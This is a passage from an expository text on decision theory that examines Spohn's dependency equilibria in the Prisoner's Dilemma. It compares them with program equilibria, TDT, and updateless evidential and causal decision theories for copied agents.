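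The difficulty is smaller for computer programs that can read each other's source code. Altair describes a program from a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz that cooperates if and only if its opponent has the same code. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev described a program that cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. He showed that this program cooperates with itself, given enough time to search for proofs. His result does not require identical code, and it relies on a version of Löb's theorem, which also caused the agent's mistake in the choice between $5 and $10. Altair does not count Slepnev's program as a true example of TDT, because it cooperates with opponents who always cooperate, which in this table gets it 3 when it could get 5 by defecting.

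### Dependency equilibria

Spohn approached the single game through the repeated one. If Ann and Bob know they will play exactly 100 rounds and reason backward as in the hundred-day Newcomb game, they defect every time and finish with 100 each instead of 300. Spohn thought this result refuted the theory of rationality behind it and proposed a new kind of equilibrium for a single round.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The game theorist Robert Aumann defined *correlated equilibria*, in which the players' acts can be correlated, for example through a random device that privately recommends an act to each. But a player who considers ignoring the recommendation still treats the other's behaviour as independent of that change. Defecting is then better for the player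 than cooperating, so mutual defection is again the only equilibrium.

Spohn changes how a player evaluates the alternatives. Let P be a joint probability distribution over pairs of acts, one for each player, and let u(a, b) be Ann's payoff when she does a and Bob does b. The value of her act is

V(a) = Σ P(b | a) × u(a, b)

where the sum runs over Bob's acts. P is a *dependency equilibrium* if every act of Ann's that has positive probability has the highest value available to her, and the same holds for Bob with his payoffs.

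This definition fails when an act has probability zero, because the probabilities conditional on it are undefined. Spohn therefore considers sequences of distributions that give every pair of acts positive probability and approach P. P is a dependency equilibrium if, for at least one such sequence, the acts with positive probability in P have the highest values in the limit. Spohn kept this definition in a shorter account published in 2007.

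Mutual cooperation satisfies it. Let ε be a small number, and consider this distribution:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 1 − ε − 2ε² | ε² |
| Ann defects | ε² | ε |

If ε is 0.01, both cooperate 98.98% of the time. When Ann does defect, Bob almost always defects too. Cooperating is therefore worth almost 3 to her and defecting about 1.04, and Bob's values are the same. As ε shrinks, these values approach 3 and 1, and the probability that both cooperate approaches 1.

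Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. Suppose that each player cooperates by accident with probability ε, independently of the other. The expected payoff is then 1 + 4ε for defecting and 3ε for cooperating. As ε goes to 0, these approach 1 and 0, so defecting is better in the limit. Spohn proves more generally that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

The choice of sequence matters. If the accidents around mutual cooperation were independent, defecting would be worth almost 5, and Ann would prefer it. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only because Spohn's definition allows her to believe that, if she defected, the chance that Bob cooperates would be at most one half in the limit. The definition does not give her a reason to believe this.

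There are also mixed equilibria, in which both acts have positive probability. One of them is:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 5/14 | 2/14 |
| Ann defects | 2/14 | 5/14 |

Whatever Ann does, Bob matches her with probability 5/7. Cooperating is worth 3 × 5/7 = 15/7, and defecting is worth 5/7 + 5 × 2/7 = 15/7. Ann is therefore indifferent between the two acts, and 5/7 is the same threshold as in TDT.

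Other equilibria favour one player. For example, suppose both cooperate with probability 0.2, only Bob cooperates with probability 0.4, and both defect with probability 0.4. Each of Ann's acts is worth 3 to her, and each of Bob's is worth 1 to him. But no dependency equilibrium of this game gives either player more than 3. In every equilibrium except mutual defection, both players cooperate with positive probability, and cooperating can't be worth more than 3. Mutual cooperation is therefore at least as good for each player as any other equilibrium, as Spohn also found with a slightly different table.

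### What connects the players

Taken literally, a dependency equilibrium seems to require Ann's act to influence Bob's and his to influence hers, which would be a causal loop. Spohn avoids the loop by separating acts from decisions, as he did in Newcomb's problem:

```
Ann's decision <--> Bob's decision
Ann's decision --> Ann's act
Bob's decision --> Bob's act
```

Spohn adds the double arrow to his usual graphs. He treats the two decisions as states that last for some time, so they can influence each other before either player acts, although neither act influences the other. He calls such decisions "entangled".

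An early commitment by one player would not be enough for mutual cooperation. If Bob only acted and Ann only predicted him, she would defect whatever he had decided because, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, she has her own payoffs to consider. For both to cooperate, each player's decision has to respond to the other's.

It is hard to see how this could happen between two prisoners who cannot communicate. Spohn accepts that one may leave out the double arrow, and that both players should then defect. But he claims that they may also see their decisions as entangled, even without communicating, because both understand what rationality requires. In the dialogue at the end of the 2003 article, his spokesman asks why people should not be entangled if photons can be. The sceptic finds this far-fetched, and the comparison does not identify any process that connects the prisoners.

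In 2007 Spohn suggested that the players' decisions are "somehow jointly caused". A common cause is easier to find than mutual influence, since two people might have had the same teacher or upbringing. Spohn and colleagues also trace the players' entangled beliefs to a common cause that both players believe in. They consider the objection that a player's choice is an intervention, which would cut her act off from any such cause.

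Spohn's 2012 truncated reduction makes this objection more pressing. If a shared upbringing causes both decisions, it is an earlier cause of Ann's decision, like the unknown factor in Eells's graph. The reduction cuts the link between the upbringing and her act, so she should defect. The players' acts remain connected only if her decision influences his, or if one shared state counts as the decision of both.

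Copying can provide such a state. Suppose Ann decides to cooperate with any copy of herself, and someone then copies her to make Bob. Her decision is a common cause of both acts, so the reduction adds an arrow from her act to his. Cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1, and this requires no mutual influence. If she was still undecided when she was copied, her earlier state is the common cause, and Spohn's theory recommends defecting.

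### Choosing and keeping the equilibrium

Even if the players' decisions are entangled, mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Spohn selects mutual cooperation because it gives both players the highest conditional expected utility. The sceptic in the dialogue complains that this sounds as if the players should choose their beliefs for the sake of their payoffs. Spohn's character denies this and says that the players believe in their common rationality, which affects what each expects of the other.

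This reply needs a further premise. Belief in common rationality leads Ann to expect cooperation only if rational players cooperate, which is what Spohn is trying to show. If rational players defect, the same belief leads her to expect defection. Spohn criticizes the mirror principle for failing to exclude mutual defection, but the same criticism applies to dependency equilibria until he adds a rule for selecting among them. Choosing the equilibrium that is best for everyone is a natural rule for this game, but it does not always give an answer. If two friends want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky, neither concert is better for both. Spohn leaves such cases to the theory of bargaining.

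The sceptic's strongest objection is that either player can break the entanglement. Once Bob has settled on cooperating, Ann gets 5 by reconsidering and defecting, but only 3 by keeping to her decision. Bob can see this and has the same opportunity. Spohn's character calls this "the hardest question of all". He says that in the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem, an agent who was not firmly committed would lose the reward herself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ann's commitment is to Bob, and breaking it seems to harm him rather than her. He suggests that there may be joint commitments that it is irrational for an individual to violate, but he does not develop the idea.

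Earlier in the 2003 article, Spohn says that full rationality demands cooperation, but in the dialogue he insists only that the players *may* see their decisions as entangled and that cooperating is then rational. The weaker claim is enough for his purpose in the repeated game, because backward reasoning cannot begin unless defection is the only rational choice in the last round. Altair writes that Spohn fails to achieve mutual cooperation in the single game, but this overlooks Spohn's explicit argument for it. That argument does not, however, show why two separated players must cooperate.

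Other theorists avoid the problem by changing the game. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added earlier moves in which Ann commits herself to cooperate if Bob does, and Bob then commits himself too. Mutual cooperation becomes an ordinary Nash equilibrium, but only because some outside mechanism penalizes anyone who breaks a commitment. Spohn wanted the players' rationality to be enough for cooperation without such a mechanism.

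### Updateless agents with a common origin

Neither player observes anything informative before choosing, as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, so declining to update makes no difference. Suppose Ann's program exists at 6 a.m., someone copies it at 7 a.m. to make Bob, and the two play at 8 a.m.

Under updateless EDT, Ann cooperates. Her policy is conclusive evidence of Bob's, so a policy of cooperating is worth 3 and a policy of defecting is worth 1. Ordinary EDT gives the same figures for her acts, as long as she doesn't already know what she will do. If Bob's policy matches hers only with probability x, the threshold for cooperating is again x = 5/7.

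The objection to this route is that the correlation can come from something Ann's choice does not affect. She and her brother might adopt the same policy 80% of the time only because their parents gave them similar feelings about loyalty. By the evidential calculation, cooperating is then worth 2.4 and defecting 1.8, so an updateless EDT agent in Ann's place cooperates. *A Case for Cooperation* likewise finds that dependence due to earlier causes can make cooperation the best policy. A causal decision theorist will compare this with abstaining from gum, since nothing Ann chooses now will make her brother more loyal. A TDT agent also defects here if the upbringing affected only the siblings' feelings and not how they reason.

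The tickle defence would lead an ordinary EDT agent who knows her own feelings to defect against her brother. As in the gum case, an updateless agent cannot use that defence if the upbringing influences which policies people adopt.

Updateless CDT avoids this objection, but its advice again depends on when the policy is adopted. If Ann adopts a policy at 6 a.m., both players inherit it, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1. If she adopts one at 8 a.m., it does not influence Bob's policy, so defecting is better by 1 + p, as under CDT.

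Barnett's policy-based theory recommends cooperating even at 8 a.m., because it treats the original program as Ann's policy, and that program causes both players' acts. Two-boxers object to his treatment of Newcomb's problem on the grounds that nothing an agent does today can alter a program written earlier. That objection also applies here.
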